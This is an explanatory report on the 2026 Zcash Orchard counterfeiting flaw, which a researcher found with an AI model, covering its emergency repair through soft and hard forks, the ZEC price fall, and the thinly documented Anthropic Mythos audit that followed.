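# The Mythos security audit of Zcash, June 2026

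## Zcash, hidden balances and the Mythos model

On 12 June 2026 Zooko Wilcox, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Zcash, announced on X that the AI company Anthropic had audited Zcash's security with Mythos, a model it was then giving only to selected partners. The nonprofit Shielded Labs had asked for the audit. Wilcox wrote that it "did not find any more serious bugs in the Zcash protocol", and Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Anthropic AI Audit Found No Serious Protocol Bugs* reproduces his post. The word "more" refers to a flaw that the security researcher Taylor Hornby had found two weeks earlier with another Anthropic model. That flaw could have let someone forge coins without detection.

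ZEC, the Zcash coin, fell 31% when that flaw became public, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting*. On 4 June, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby told users on behalf of Shielded Labs, in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, that the next stage of the search had begun with Anthropic's help. For eight days, holders of ZEC did not know whether a stronger model would find a second flaw. Undetectable forgery is an unusual problem for a currency, and it arises from the way Zcash hides payments.

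### What Zcash hides

Zcash launched in October 2016 and, like Bitcoin, has a fixed limit of 21 million coins. Anyone can read Bitcoin's public ledger to see which address paid which, and how much. Zcash's own introduction, *Zcash Basics*, describes two types of address. A transparent address works like a Bitcoin address. A shielded address hides its owner's balance, and a payment from one shielded address to another hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. Outsiders can still see that a payment took place and what the fee was.

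Zcash holds these hidden balances in shielded pools. Developers have opened four, called Sprout, Sapling, Orchard and Ironwood, the last in July 2026. Orchard was the largest at the time of the Mythos audit. It held more than 4 million ZEC, most of the roughly 30% of all coins that were in shielded pools, according to The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply*.

Zcash hides amounts only within a pool. When someone moves coins between a transparent address and a pool, or from one pool to another, the amount appears on the public ledger. According to Zcash's guide to addresses and value pools, anyone can therefore add up how much a pool should contain without knowing how much any one person holds in it.

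### How the network checks a payment it cannot see

A node is a computer that keeps a copy of the ledger and checks each new payment. For a transparent payment, it can compare the amounts. For a shielded payment, it has no amounts to compare, so the sender's wallet attaches a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of data that lets the node verify that a statement is true but reveals nothing else about it. The statement is roughly "I am spending a coin that exists in this pool, I have the right to spend it, and I have recorded its value correctly."

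To make such a statement provable, developers first write it as a list of equations, called a circuit. The sender's wallet fills in the unknowns with a set of secret values called the witness, which includes keys and amounts. The wallet then computes a short proof that it has values satisfying every equation, and the node checks the proof without seeing those values. The payment also comes with public values, including a serial number derived from the coin. Nodes keep a list of used serial numbers to stop anyone from spending the same hidden coin twice.

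Writing the equations is awkward because the proof machinery handles only sums and products in a finite field (arithmetic that wraps round at some large prime number), and developers have to re-express everything else in that form (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). An earlier survey, also titled *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of requiring that a number X is not zero. A programmer would normally write that in a few characters. In a circuit, the prover usually has to supply a second number H such that X × H = 1. If the arithmetic wraps round at 7, then X = 3 passes with H = 5, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1. X = 0 can never pass, because zero times anything is zero.

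The two properties of a proof system that matter most for money are completeness and soundness. A system is complete if an honest person can always get a true statement accepted, so a completeness failure would block someone's valid payment. It is sound if a dishonest person has at most a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, and a soundness failure can let someone create coins.

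An attacker can modify their own wallet and put any values they like into the witness, so soundness depends entirely on the circuit's equations. A circuit that lacks an equation it needs is called under-constrained.

Suppose a payout must equal a secret number a times a public number B, so that out = a × B. Let B be 5, and let other equations in the circuit already fix a at 3. The multiplication part of the circuit does not read the public B directly. It works on the prover's copy of it, b, and so the circuit needs two equations:

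- out = a × b
- b = B

With both equations in place, the only payout that passes is 15. Without the second, the prover can write 7 as their copy of B and claim a payout of 21, and the remaining equation still holds because 3 × 7 = 21. A copy of 1,000 would give a payout of 3,000. The proof system still works correctly, because it shows that the listed equations hold, but the equation that would rule out these payouts is missing from the list.

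Ordinary testing tends to miss this because an honest wallet always copies B correctly and so gets 15 with or without the second equation. The audit firm zkSecurity warns in its June 2026 report on Zcash's code that a missing link between two values is invisible until a malicious prover makes them differ. The Orchard flaw was of this type. OSV's *CVE-2026-54496* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a missing "copy constraint" in a multiplication on an elliptic curve, rather than one of small whole numbers.

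Missing constraints are not unique to Zcash. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026), a paper on systems that prove they ran a program correctly, gives an example in which a missing constraint lets 3 + 1 come out as either 4 or 7. Chaliasos and colleagues reviewed 141 reported vulnerabilities in proof systems and applications of this kind, and list under-constrained circuits among the most pressing problems.

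Soundness can also fail in the cryptographic proof system underneath the circuit or in the code that checks the finished proofs, according to Kolozyan and colleagues. A flaw disclosed in February 2019 could have allowed counterfeiting through the proof system Zcash used before Sapling. Examining one of these layers reveals little about the others, so the significance of an audit of "Zcash" that found nothing depends on which layers it covered.

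### The turnstile

Zcash has a second line of defence that does not depend on the proofs. Amounts are public when they enter or leave a pool, so every node can keep a running tally of both. Under a rule known as the turnstile, no more may leave a pool than has entered it. According to the rule quoted in the Zcash Foundation's design notes for its node software, all nodes must reject a block of payments that would make a pool's balance negative.

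If 100 coins have entered a pool and 60 have left, at most 40 more can leave, no matter how many coins someone has forged inside it. The turnstile thus protects the total supply, and forged coins from this pool can't dilute transparent ZEC or ZEC in other pools.

It protects the people inside much less. Suppose honest users own the remaining 40 coins, and a forger creates 25 more and withdraws them first. Nodes accept the withdrawal because 25 is less than 40, and the tally falls to 15. The honest users can then withdraw only 15 of their 40 coins, and the forgery is detected when one of them tries to withdraw a sixteenth.

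The turnstile counts coins but cannot distinguish real ones from forged ones. Some public explanations blur this. ZODL's *What is the turnstile in Zcash?* describes genuine coins passing through and anything illegitimate being left stranded. Galaxy Research, the research arm of a cryptocurrency investment firm, seems more accurate when it writes that a shortfall "lands on whoever leaves last". With more than 4 million ZEC in Orchard, a forger could in principle have withdrawn a great deal before the tally approached zero.

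While coins remain in the pool, the turnstile also cannot show whether anyone has forged coins in the past, because a positive balance is consistent with either no forgery or a moderate amount. Wilcox and colleagues thought earlier exploitation of the Orchard flaw was unlikely, but wrote that cryptography alone could not settle the question.

### The organisations

No single company runs Zcash, and several bodies had a hand in the events of 2026.

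- Shielded Labs, a Swiss nonprofit that supports Zcash development, engaged Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws and later requested the Mythos audit.
- Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers led the repair of the Orchard flaw, is the former staff of the Electric Coin Company, which launched Zcash. They all resigned in January after a dispute with the board of its parent nonprofit, as reported in The Block's *Zcash developers quit, form new company after board clash* (2026), and took the new name in February, according to ForkLog.
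- The Zcash Foundation, formed in 2017, maintains Zebra, the node software mentioned above.
- Project Tachyon works on making shielded payments practical for far more users, and the associated Tachyon Foundation commissioned zkSecurity's review.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), was almost entirely about security. The announcement said the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

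That skill is as useful to attackers as to defenders, so Anthropic did not release the model generally. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave early access to organisations whose software many others depend on, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became common. The eleven launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

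On the Zcash forum, a user raised the same fear in reply to the Shielded Labs statement, asking what would happen if a North Korean hacker found the next bug first, possibly using Mythos.

On 2 June, ten days before Wilcox's post, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A cryptocurrency of Zcash's size would not be an obvious candidate by that measure. But Wilcox's post describes an audit run by Anthropic itself rather than membership of the programme, so nobody at Shielded Labs would have needed access to the model.

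In October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing members into a wider, three-tier scheme through which security professionals can apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1.

Outside commentators mostly thought it made sense to let large vendors go first. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cautions that language models do best on software resembling what they trained on, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and are likely to do worse on specialised systems. Zcash's code is public, but circuits are a small and unusual area of programming, so it isn't obvious how well models would do on them.

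### Three kinds of review

In a human audit, specialists examine an agreed part of the code for an agreed time, compare it with the specification and report what they find. Experts scrutinized Orchard for years and missed the flaw. ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* sensibly concludes that a review can show that nobody found a problem, but not that none exists.

In an AI-assisted audit, a model does much of the searching. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how zkSecurity does this. The firm first runs a model over the code with a simple prompt, then again with instructions written by its experts, and repeats the process when better models come out. The model produces candidate findings, and people then have to confirm that each flaw is real, work out whom it affects and tell the developers. The outcome therefore depends on the model, the harness (the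 software and instructions that steer it) and the people who review its reports, so "an audit with Mythos" could mean many different things.

These two kinds are becoming harder to tell apart. Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed only 12 auditors, but 10 of them already used language models interactively. The researchers also tested six older automatic checkers on real bugs in code written in Circom, a popular language for writing circuits. Together, the checkers caught 32 of 70 bugs when the faulty code stood alone, and 11 of 56 when it sat inside its full project.

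Formal verification requires a mathematical proof that a computer can check step by step. For the toy circuit, the theorem would be that out = a × B for any values the prover writes down that satisfy all the equations. This covers every possible witness, including the ones no tester would think of. With both equations present, the proof takes one line, which substitutes B for b. Without the second equation, no proof exists because b = 7 is a counterexample, and anyone trying to write one gets stuck at the step that needs the missing equation.

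AI has also reduced the work this takes. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits used AI agents to model another zero-knowledge system in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, producing 95 machine-checked proofs.

The weak point is that the equations proved may not match the software that runs. Someone has to state the theorem and, unless a tool extracts the equations directly from the software, copy them into the proof checker. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a misstated theorem will pass the checker and establish nothing. A copying error causes a similar problem. If the person translating the toy circuit added b = B out of habit, the proof would go through, but the real circuit would still pay out 21.

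## The coin-forging flaw found in May 2026

Shielded Labs hired security researcher Taylor Hornby in April 2026 because others had begun to find serious bugs in Zcash with AI. In March, an outside researcher had used AI to find a critical flaw in zcashd, Zcash's original node software, that everyone had missed for nearly six years. That researcher and three others then found more flaws in zcashd and Zebra. Shielded Labs told the Zcash forum that it expected more reports and that Hornby would work part-time for three months.

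Hornby knew Zcash well from his time as a security engineer at the Electric Coin Company. He started straight away, using AI tools alongside older methods. Anthropic released the Claude Opus 4.8 model on Thursday 28 May, and Hornby found the Orchard flaw the next evening. Schneier on Security's *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) called this "fast enough to be embarrassing".

### How Hornby found it

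Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026) retells Hornby's account of the evening. He had built a harness called "zcash-full-stack-auditor", which ran Opus 4.8 at maximum effort as a group of agents. He had it check halo2, the proof system behind Orchard, and the Orchard circuit for soundness and privacy failures. At about 6 p.m., one agent flagged a flaw that would apparently let someone spend the same Orchard coin twice.

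Hornby then checked whether the flaw was real. With Claude's help, he wrote a test against a similar circuit and then tried it on the real one. He then built a full test in regtest, a private network on his own machine that applies the same validation rules as the live one. There he repeatedly doubled the value of a coin, which takes 24 doublings to pass 10 million ZEC when starting from 1 ZEC. His test wallet ended up with more than 10 million ZEC, about 60% of all the ZEC then in existence, but none of it entered the public network. The work took roughly six hours, and Hornby said the model needed little guidance beyond a few hints.

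It's hard to say how much the model contributed to the discovery. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) argues that neither the expert nor the AI was enough alone, because years of human review and earlier audits with older models had all missed the flaw. The dates suggest that the new model mattered. Hornby had been using AI tools on Zcash since April, and he found the flaw within about a day of the release of Opus 4.8. But Wilcox and colleagues also describe the successful review as "highly targeted", so Hornby may have changed which code he examined as well as which model he used. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run an older model with the same harness on the same circuit.

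Opus 4.8 found the flaw about 25% of the time, according to the podcast notes for Audible's *Claude Found a Zcash Counterfeiting Bug*. This is the only figure for how reliably the model found it, and the source is weak. The notes don't explain how the rate was measured. If the figure is right and each run is independent, a single run would miss the flaw three times in four, but ten runs would find it at least once about 94% of the time, so repeated runs would have given Hornby, or anyone else looking, a much better chance of finding it.

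Hornby was not the only one searching Zcash with AI. The security firm Least Authority spent seven weeks on a separate AI-assisted audit.

### What the circuit failed to check

Zcash's developers call a hidden coin a note, and a note can have any value. Nodes keep a list of used serial numbers to stop double-spending, which works only if each note has exactly one serial number. That number depends partly on the owner's secret keys, so the circuit must check that the spender used the keys that belong to that note.

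It does this with a multiplication on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third. Multiplying a point by a number means adding the point to itself that many times. Every Orchard address determines two points, and the second is the first multiplied by a number derived from the owner's keys. If multiplying the first point by the number derived from a spender's keys gives the second point, the spender has the right keys.

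The number is very large, so the circuit multiplies in a loop of doublings and additions, and most passes through the loop use their own copy of the starting point. The circuit had an equation requiring those copies to equal one another, but none requiring any of them to equal the real starting point. In the earlier toy circuit, this would be like making the prover write down b several times and checking that the b's agree, without comparing them with B.

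According to OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the fullest public advisory on the flaw, a dishonest prover could bypass the check that ties a spend to the right keys. The prover could then spend the same note several times, each time with a different serial number that looked valid. The advisory rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10.

The repair ties the first copy to the real starting point, and the existing equation extends that tie to the other copies. Reviewers may have missed the problem partly because of that equation. Someone reading the loop would have found a correct constraint on the values that needed one, but that constraint was not sufficient by itself.

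The faulty code was in halo2_gadgets, a library that projects other than Zcash can use. ZODL passed the details to the maintainers of other protocols that had adopted Orchard's technology.

### Four days of repair

Hornby sent his report to ZODL shortly before midnight, Mountain time, on the Friday he found the flaw. According to ZODL's account, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the engineers Daira-Emma Hopwood, Kris Nuttycombe and Jack Grigg confirmed the flaw within hours. By the end of Saturday they had a plan and had told ZODL's chief executive, Josh Swihart, who began organising the response.

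Anyone can read the code of Zcash's node software, so a patch adding the missing equation would have revealed the flaw to attackers while the live network still accepted false proofs. ZODL therefore split the repair into a soft fork and a hard fork.

A soft fork makes the network's rules stricter, so software that hasn't been updated still accepts the new blocks. This one made nodes reject every transaction that used Orchard. An attacker reading the patch could learn that Orchard had a flaw, but not what the flaw was.

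The hard fork, NU6.2, then introduced the corrected circuit. Nodes check proofs against a verifying key computed from the circuit. Changing a single equation changes the key, and a node with the old key would reject proofs made for the new circuit, so everyone had to switch at the same block.

Published dates for these events differ by a day, mostly because of time zones. The table uses the advisory's times where available and ZODL's otherwise, converted to UTC. It treats ZODL's "EST" as Eastern daylight time, which was in force in June.

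| Event | Local time in the US | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Hornby reports the flaw to ZODL | 29 May, 23:53 MDT | 30 May, 05:53 |
| ZODL acknowledges the report | 30 May, 06:30 MDT | 30 May, 12:30 |
| ZODL begins to tell miners and exchanges | 31 May, evening | night of 31 May |
| Miners and exchanges receive new software | 1 June, about 19:30 EDT | 1 June, about 23:30 |
| Planned time of the soft fork; the attempt fails | 1 June, 22:00 EDT | 2 June, 02:00 |
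| Soft fork disables Orchard at block 3,363,426 | 1 June, about 21:30 MDT | 2 June, about 03:30 |
| Network settles on the new rules | 2 June, about 03:00 EDT | 2 June, about 07:00 |
| NU6.2 reopens Orchard at block 3,364,600 | 3 June, 00:05 EDT | 3 June, 04:05 |

Wilcox and colleagues date the emergency fix to 1 June and the end of the response to 2 June. Both dates are correct in Mountain time.

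The disagreement over the soft fork's time has a different cause. Live Bitcoin News puts the successful soft fork at around 02:00 UTC, the time ZODL had planned for the first attempt. Zcash's release notes for zcashd 6.12.5 give an activation height of 3,363,366, apparently for that attempt, and the soft fork took effect 60 blocks later. The block numbers support the advisory's time. NU6.2 came 1,174 blocks after the soft fork, at 04:05 UTC on 3 June. Zcash aims for a block every 75 seconds, which places the soft fork at about 03:37 UTC on 2 June.

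Miners received the software only about two and a half hours before the planned activation, and ZODL blames "coordination challenges" for the failure of the first attempt. Miners also had to decide whether to trust an urgent patch that switched off the currency's main privacy feature. Swihart later wrote that some mining pools and exchanges had asked for code reviews and that ZODL had responded, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* (2026). He credited two large mining pools, ViaBTC and Foundry, with a key part in the coordination.

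Orchard stayed closed for about 24.5 hours. The repair took just under four days from Hornby's report to the hard fork, which was fast for a network that no single company controls.

The upgrade went less smoothly for some users. The release notes for the Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 5.0.0 (NU6.2)* (2026) warned that a node which had followed the wrong chain past the activation height might have to download everything again. On the forum, a Cake Wallet customer reported being unable to send coins and asked whether they were lost. Another user thought that Foundry, with perhaps 30% of the mining power, was still on the old chain. Others explained that the coins were safe and that wallets only needed updates, which their makers would normally have had far longer to prepare.

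### How much a forger could have taken

In a post on Wednesday 3 June, the Zcash Foundation wrote that someone could have double-spent within Orchard but could not have inflated the total supply, because a rule called the turnstile prevents more ZEC from leaving a pool than has entered it. The next day, Wilcox and colleagues wrote that the flaw could have produced an "unlimited" amount of counterfeit ZEC within Orchard. The Defiant presented the two descriptions together.

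Both are accurate because they measure different things. There was no limit inside the pool, and Hornby's test wallet ended up with more than twice as much ZEC as Orchard held. The turnstile limited the amount that could leave, but that limit was high. ZecHub's *Zcash Ecosystem Digest* (2026) gives Orchard's balance in early April as 4,537,815 ZEC, out of 16,642,081 in existence. A forger could in principle have withdrawn 27% of all ZEC. At the price just before the disclosure, around $630, that was worth about $2.9 billion, although nobody could have sold so much without driving the price down.

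People with money in Orchard would have borne the loss, even though the total supply was safe. Because forged notes look the same as real ones, a forger could also have used them to pay other Orchard users without taking anything out of the pool. The recipients would then have held claims on coins that didn't exist.

The turnstile had also needed repair that spring. On 4 April the researcher Alex "Scalar" Sol, who had also reported the March flaw, disclosed several more bugs, one of which could have been used to disable the turnstile. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (2026) said this bug was harmless without "a separate, additional counterfeiting vulnerability". Orchard had such a vulnerability, though nobody knew it at the time. Until the April patches, an attacker who knew of both flaws might have taken more than the pool's balance. The announcement adds that anyone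 could have seen such a violation on the public ledger, so it is much less likely to have happened unnoticed than forgery inside the pool.

The advisory also describes a risk of theft, which Wilcox and colleagues did not mention. The failed check was supposed to confirm that the spender had the right keys, including the one that authorises a payment. An attacker who knew the contents of someone else's note could therefore have forged the authorisation and spent the note.

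The pool is designed to hide what notes contain, so in practice the attacker would probably have needed the victim's incoming viewing key to learn a note's contents. This key lets software see the payments a person receives but not spend them. The advisory gives the example of someone who keeps their spending keys on a hardware wallet, a separate device built to protect them, and checks their balance through an app on a computer. The hardware wallet should have kept the money safe even if the attacker broke into the computer, but the flaw removed that protection.

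Theft would have affected far fewer people than forgery, because the attacker would have had to compromise each victim separately. But the turnstile doesn't protect against theft, because the thief spends a real note once and the pool's accounts still balance. According to the advisory, this might have made theft more attractive to an attacker who wanted to stay hidden.

### Whether anyone had used it before

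The flaw was in Orchard from the day the pool opened, 31 May 2022. ZODL wrote that there was "no evidence that the vulnerability was exploited", and the advisory says the same. But investigators would have found no evidence even if someone had forged a moderate number of coins, because a double-spend looks the same on the ledger as two ordinary payments. According to the advisory, analysts could search for suspicious patterns, such as many notes appearing and then merging, but the results would be inconclusive because honest users' behaviour varies so much.

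The absence of evidence means a bit more for theft, because a victim would eventually try to spend the money and fail. Even then, they would probably conclude that someone had stolen their keys.

The public flows rule out the most extreme case, in which a forger emptied Orchard, because everyone would have seen the balance fall to zero. Instead it was above 4 million ZEC, and in the week to 5 April ZecHub recorded about 24,600 more ZEC going in than coming out. The flows don't rule out a forger who withdrew coins slowly. Someone who took out 20,000 ZEC a year would have removed less annually than the pool gained in that one week. As BlockSec notes, small withdrawals over time would never have set off the turnstile.

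Wilcox and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking earlier exploitation unlikely. The best is that the flaw was very hard to find. Many of the world's best cryptographers had studied Orchard for years without noticing it, and if they couldn't find it, few criminals could have. Earlier audits with older AI models also missed it, which suggests that until the last days of May an attacker couldn't simply have asked an AI to find it.

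Still, the argument covers only people who would have reported the flaw. A dishonest cryptographer would have kept quiet, so the public record would look the same whether or not one had found it. People can also find flaws like this without AI. Fortune (2019) reported that the researchers Sean Bowe and Ariel Gabizon discovered the earlier Zcash counterfeiting flaw, which was disclosed in February 2019. The reward for finding another was obvious, and the code was public for four years.

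Shielded Labs also argued that Hornby had probably found the flaw before any attacker, because he is among the most skilled people in the world at this work, was looking for exactly this kind of flaw, and had a custom harness and the newest tools. This argument is persuasive for the period after Opus 4.8 came out. If finding the flaw required a model that strong, attackers had about five days between its release and the soft fork, and Hornby reported the flaw within the first day. The argument doesn't apply to someone who might have found the flaw by hand in 2023.

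As part of that argument, the statement describes Hornby's AI tools as "available only to white-hat security researchers", who look for flaws to get them fixed. This seems to conflict with its account of him using Opus 4.8 shortly after the model's release. He may have had some special form of access, but the statement doesn't explain this.

The remaining reason, the speed of the repair, is the weakest. It limited the danger only after Hornby found the flaw, a period of about three days out of the 1,463 that the flaw was live.

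Shielded Labs' conclusion seems reasonable, because exploiting the flaw required rare skill and there is no sign of a large theft. But the conclusion depends on how many people are both capable and dishonest, which nobody can reliably estimate, and Shielded Labs exists to support Zcash. Wilcox and colleagues told users not to rely on their assessment, "or anyone else's". They proposed moving everyone's coins into a new pool through the turnstile, an idea that became the Ironwood upgrade.

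Forum users asked what would happen if someone had already forged coins. One wanted to know who would compensate the people affected, and whether innocent holders would lose their money. Another worried that a forger could move fake coins into the new pool before honest users had moved their real ones.

### The fall in the price of ZEC

Reports of how far ZEC fell range from 31% to 60%, largely because they cover different periods. At 11 p.m. Eastern time on 4 June, the day of Shielded Labs' statement, the price was $409.64, and The Block reported that much of the day's 31% fall had come in the five hours after the statement. The next day the price fell to a low of about $303, 52% below its level of around $630 before the disclosure. By 8 June it had recovered to $428.67, still about a third below its price before the disclosure.

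CryptoSlate's *Zcash loses over $5 billion after AI finds 4-year bug*, which covered the low, put the loss of market value at more than $5 billion. This fits the other figures, since a drop of $327 on each of 16.6 million coins comes to $5.4 billion. On 10 June, Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News reported a fall of roughly 60% and more than $4 billion. These figures fit less well, since a 60% fall from $630 would have taken the price to about $250, well below the low that The Block recorded. The same day, BlockSec reported a fall of over 40% and more than $100 million in liquidations, the forced closing of traders' positions when the market moves against them.

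The fall came oddly late, since the public knew about the emergency before 4 June. Orchard had been shut for a day, and the Zcash Foundation had said that the flaw could have allowed double-spending. Live Bitcoin News covered the upgrade under a headline about ZEC heading for a breakout at $610. The price collapsed only after Wilcox and colleagues said the same flaw could have produced unlimited, undetectable counterfeits and admitted that nobody could prove it had never been used. Other things may have moved the market that week, but traders seem to have taken the first description as news of a repair and the second as a reason to doubt the currency. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, announced that he had sold all his ZEC.

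Some holders worried more about future bugs than about past counterfeiting. One forum user believed that no counterfeit ZEC existed, and thought the market had instead become aware of the risk that AI would find more bugs of the same kind. The user wrote that wealthy people who lose money to a bug in ordinary finance can make a claim against a bank or an insurer, but in cryptocurrency the money is gone for good. The user concluded that no one with a fortune to protect would trust zero-knowledge technology without a guarantee that it had no bugs.

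## The Mythos audit and what is known of it

Wilcox announced the result of the Mythos audit on 12 June in a five-sentence post on X, which Bitcoinist reproduced. He reported the request and the result but offered no guarantee. He also thanked Anthropic for helping to protect Zcash users, said that Shielded Labs and others were still working to harden Zcash's security, and told readers to stay tuned for updates.

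Nearly everything public about the audit comes from that post and from one by Jason McGee, who co-wrote the Shielded Labs statement of 4 June. As of early December 2026, neither Shielded Labs nor Anthropic appears to have published a report on the audit, so any account of what Mythos examined and found depends mostly on Wilcox's wording.

### What the announcement covers

Wilcox wrote that the audit "did not find any more serious bugs in the Zcash protocol". He almost certainly meant that Mythos found no further serious bugs after the Orchard flaw. He was writing for holders who wanted to know whether there was a second flaw, and the press took him that way. His words could also mean that Mythos found no bugs more serious than the Orchard flaw. That would be a much weaker result, since few bugs could be worse for a currency than undetectable forgery.

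He didn't say what counts as "serious". The Orchard flaw would qualify under any definition, but a bug that let an attacker crash some nodes, or guess that two hidden payments came from the same person, might not. His statement would be true whether Mythos found nothing or found thirty small problems that developers were quietly repairing.

A bug's severity can also depend on what other bugs exist. The turnstile bug disclosed in April was dangerous only in combination with a flaw like the one in Orchard, so a reviewer grading it alone could reasonably have called it minor. Whoever sorted the Mythos findings would have faced the same difficulty with any such bug.

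"Protocol" is the vaguest word in the sentence. In its narrow sense, it means the rules that all Zcash software must follow, set out in a written specification. The Orchard flaw was in the code of a library that developers used to build the circuit. Since Wilcox wrote "more", he was presumably counting that flaw as a protocol bug and using "protocol" to include at least the circuits as well as the written rules.

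It is less clear whether he meant node software such as Zebra and zcashd. Nodes enforce the turnstile and check every proof, so a bug there can do as much damage as one in a circuit, and most of the flaws researchers reported in the spring were in node software. The result probably does not cover wallets. *ZecSec*, a collection of Zcash security reviews from Hornby's firm, Defuse Security, includes 2023 audits of a command-line wallet and of an app for using shielded Zcash with a Ledger hardware wallet. A bug in either could cost its users money without being a bug in the protocol.

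In the post, Wilcox described an audit of "Zcash" but gave a result for "the Zcash protocol", which is narrower. The difference may just be loose wording. But if Anthropic did run Mythos on wallets or other surrounding software, Wilcox didn't report those results.

Wilcox also has an interest in the outcome, because good news about Zcash helps the two organisations he works with. He told Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that he was chief product officer at Shielded Labs and an adviser to Cypherpunk, a company that holds ZEC as a treasury asset.

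Still, there are reasons to believe Wilcox. Eight days earlier he had signed a statement that helped halve the price of ZEC, so he was willing to publish bad news. Anthropic could also have contradicted him. If Mythos had found a second critical flaw, the developers would have needed to keep it secret while they repaired it, as they did with the first, but Wilcox could have done that by posting nothing. The main problem with his statement is that it contains so little information.

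### What nobody has published

| Detail | What is public |
|---|---|
| Who ran the model | Anthropic, according to Wilcox |
| Who supplied the prompts | Shielded Labs, according to press reports |
| Version of Mythos | Not stated |
| Code covered | Not stated, beyond "Zcash" |
| Running time | Not stated |
| Cost, and who paid it | Not stated |
| Number of lesser findings | Not stated |
| Who checked the output | Not stated |

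"Mythos" could mean either Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been using since the spring, or its successor, Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, three days before Wilcox's post. On 4 June, Wilcox and colleagues had written that the next stage of their AI research was already under way with help from Hornby and Anthropic. If they meant the Mythos audit, as seems likely, it began before Mythos 5 was released, which suggests that Anthropic used Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was running the audit itself, so it could have used Mythos 5 before releasing it or changed models partway through.

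Based on the same dates, at least eight days passed between the start of the work and the announcement, again assuming that the 4 June statement refers to this audit. Nobody has said how much of that time the model spent running. It could have run for a week, or for an afternoon while people spent the rest of the time on preparation and checking.

The missing code version matters more than usual because developers had replaced the Orchard circuit only days earlier. Anthropic could have examined the code from before the repair, after it, or both. Bitcoinist listed the exact code version and the commit range (the span of recorded changes under review) among the details that Shielded Labs might still publish. Other auditors publish such details; zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash*, for example, states its dates, code versions and limits. The Mythos audit can't have covered code written after 12 June,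 such as later work on Ironwood.

The evidence about the prompts is somewhat better. Yellow's *Zcash Gets Rare Relief As Mythos Finds No New Protocol Flaws* reported that Shielded Labs supplied them. The article gives no source and is unreliable on other details. For example, it says the soft fork reopened Orchard, when the fork actually closed it. But MEXC's *Anthropic's Mythos audit finds no serious bugs in Zcash* (2026), a news article republished by a cryptocurrency exchange, traces the claim to McGee's post on X and adds that Defuse Security developed the prompts. McGee was well placed to know, because he had co-written the Shielded Labs statement with Wilcox and Hornby, though the article describes him as "a community figure".

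If McGee is right, Hornby's firm decided much of what Mythos looked for, and Anthropic provided the model and ran it. This fits the 4 June statement, which named Hornby and Anthropic together. The audit would then be partly a continuation of Hornby's own search with a stronger model, rather than a fresh outside review. His involvement probably helped, since he knew Zcash well and had just found its worst known flaw. It may also have led Mythos to overlook any places where he wrongly thought flaws were unlikely. It is unclear from McGee's reported comments whether Anthropic also used the harness with which Hornby had found the Orchard flaw.

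Shielded Labs has a reasonable motive for keeping the prompts private, since an attacker could use them too. That reason doesn't apply to the number of lesser findings or the name of whoever checked them, which would be of little use to an attacker.

The checking matters even for a clean result. If Mythos flagged anything in June, a person or another model must have judged it to be false or minor, and outsiders could not have distinguished a wrong judgement from a clean audit. In August, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reported that Anthropic was opening Mythos 5 to corporate security teams on condition of human review. It is unknown whether anyone applied a similar rule to the Zcash audit.

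It's also unclear whether Wilcox promised a report. According to Yellow, the team said it would give more detail on the findings and the review in a later update. But in Wilcox's post, "Stay tuned for updates" comes right after the sentence on hardening work, and *Zcash audit finds no new critical flaws after Anthropic review*, a crypto.news article, interprets it as a promise of news about that work. Yellow may have been relying on McGee.

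### How Shielded Labs came to have Mythos run on Zcash

Shielded Labs was small for an organisation getting this kind of help. When it published its statement on 4 June, it was still looking for a head of security and a cryptographer.

Wilcox's explanation is that Shielded Labs asked. Neither side has said who approached whom at Anthropic, when they first spoke, or why the company agreed. Anthropic may have agreed because another of its models had just found a flaw in a currency worth billions of dollars, and a stronger model might find more. It may also have helped that Hornby was available and that Zcash's code is public, so Anthropic could start without negotiating access.

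Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported in April that Anthropic was giving Glasswing participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donating another $4 million to open-source security. Nobody has said whether the Zcash audit drew on either sum. MEXC's article describes Shielded Labs as "commissioning" the audit, which suggests a paid contract. Wilcox mentioned only a request and thanked Anthropic for its help, which sounds more like a favour.

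### How the press reported it

Bitcoinist was among the more careful outlets. It wrote that the absence of new serious bugs "does not mean Zcash is risk-free", and said it had based its article on Wilcox's announcement. The article also contains several sentences that appear to be instructions to its writer, left in by mistake. One is a sensible warning not to imply that Anthropic carried out a full human-led audit unless official sources confirm it.

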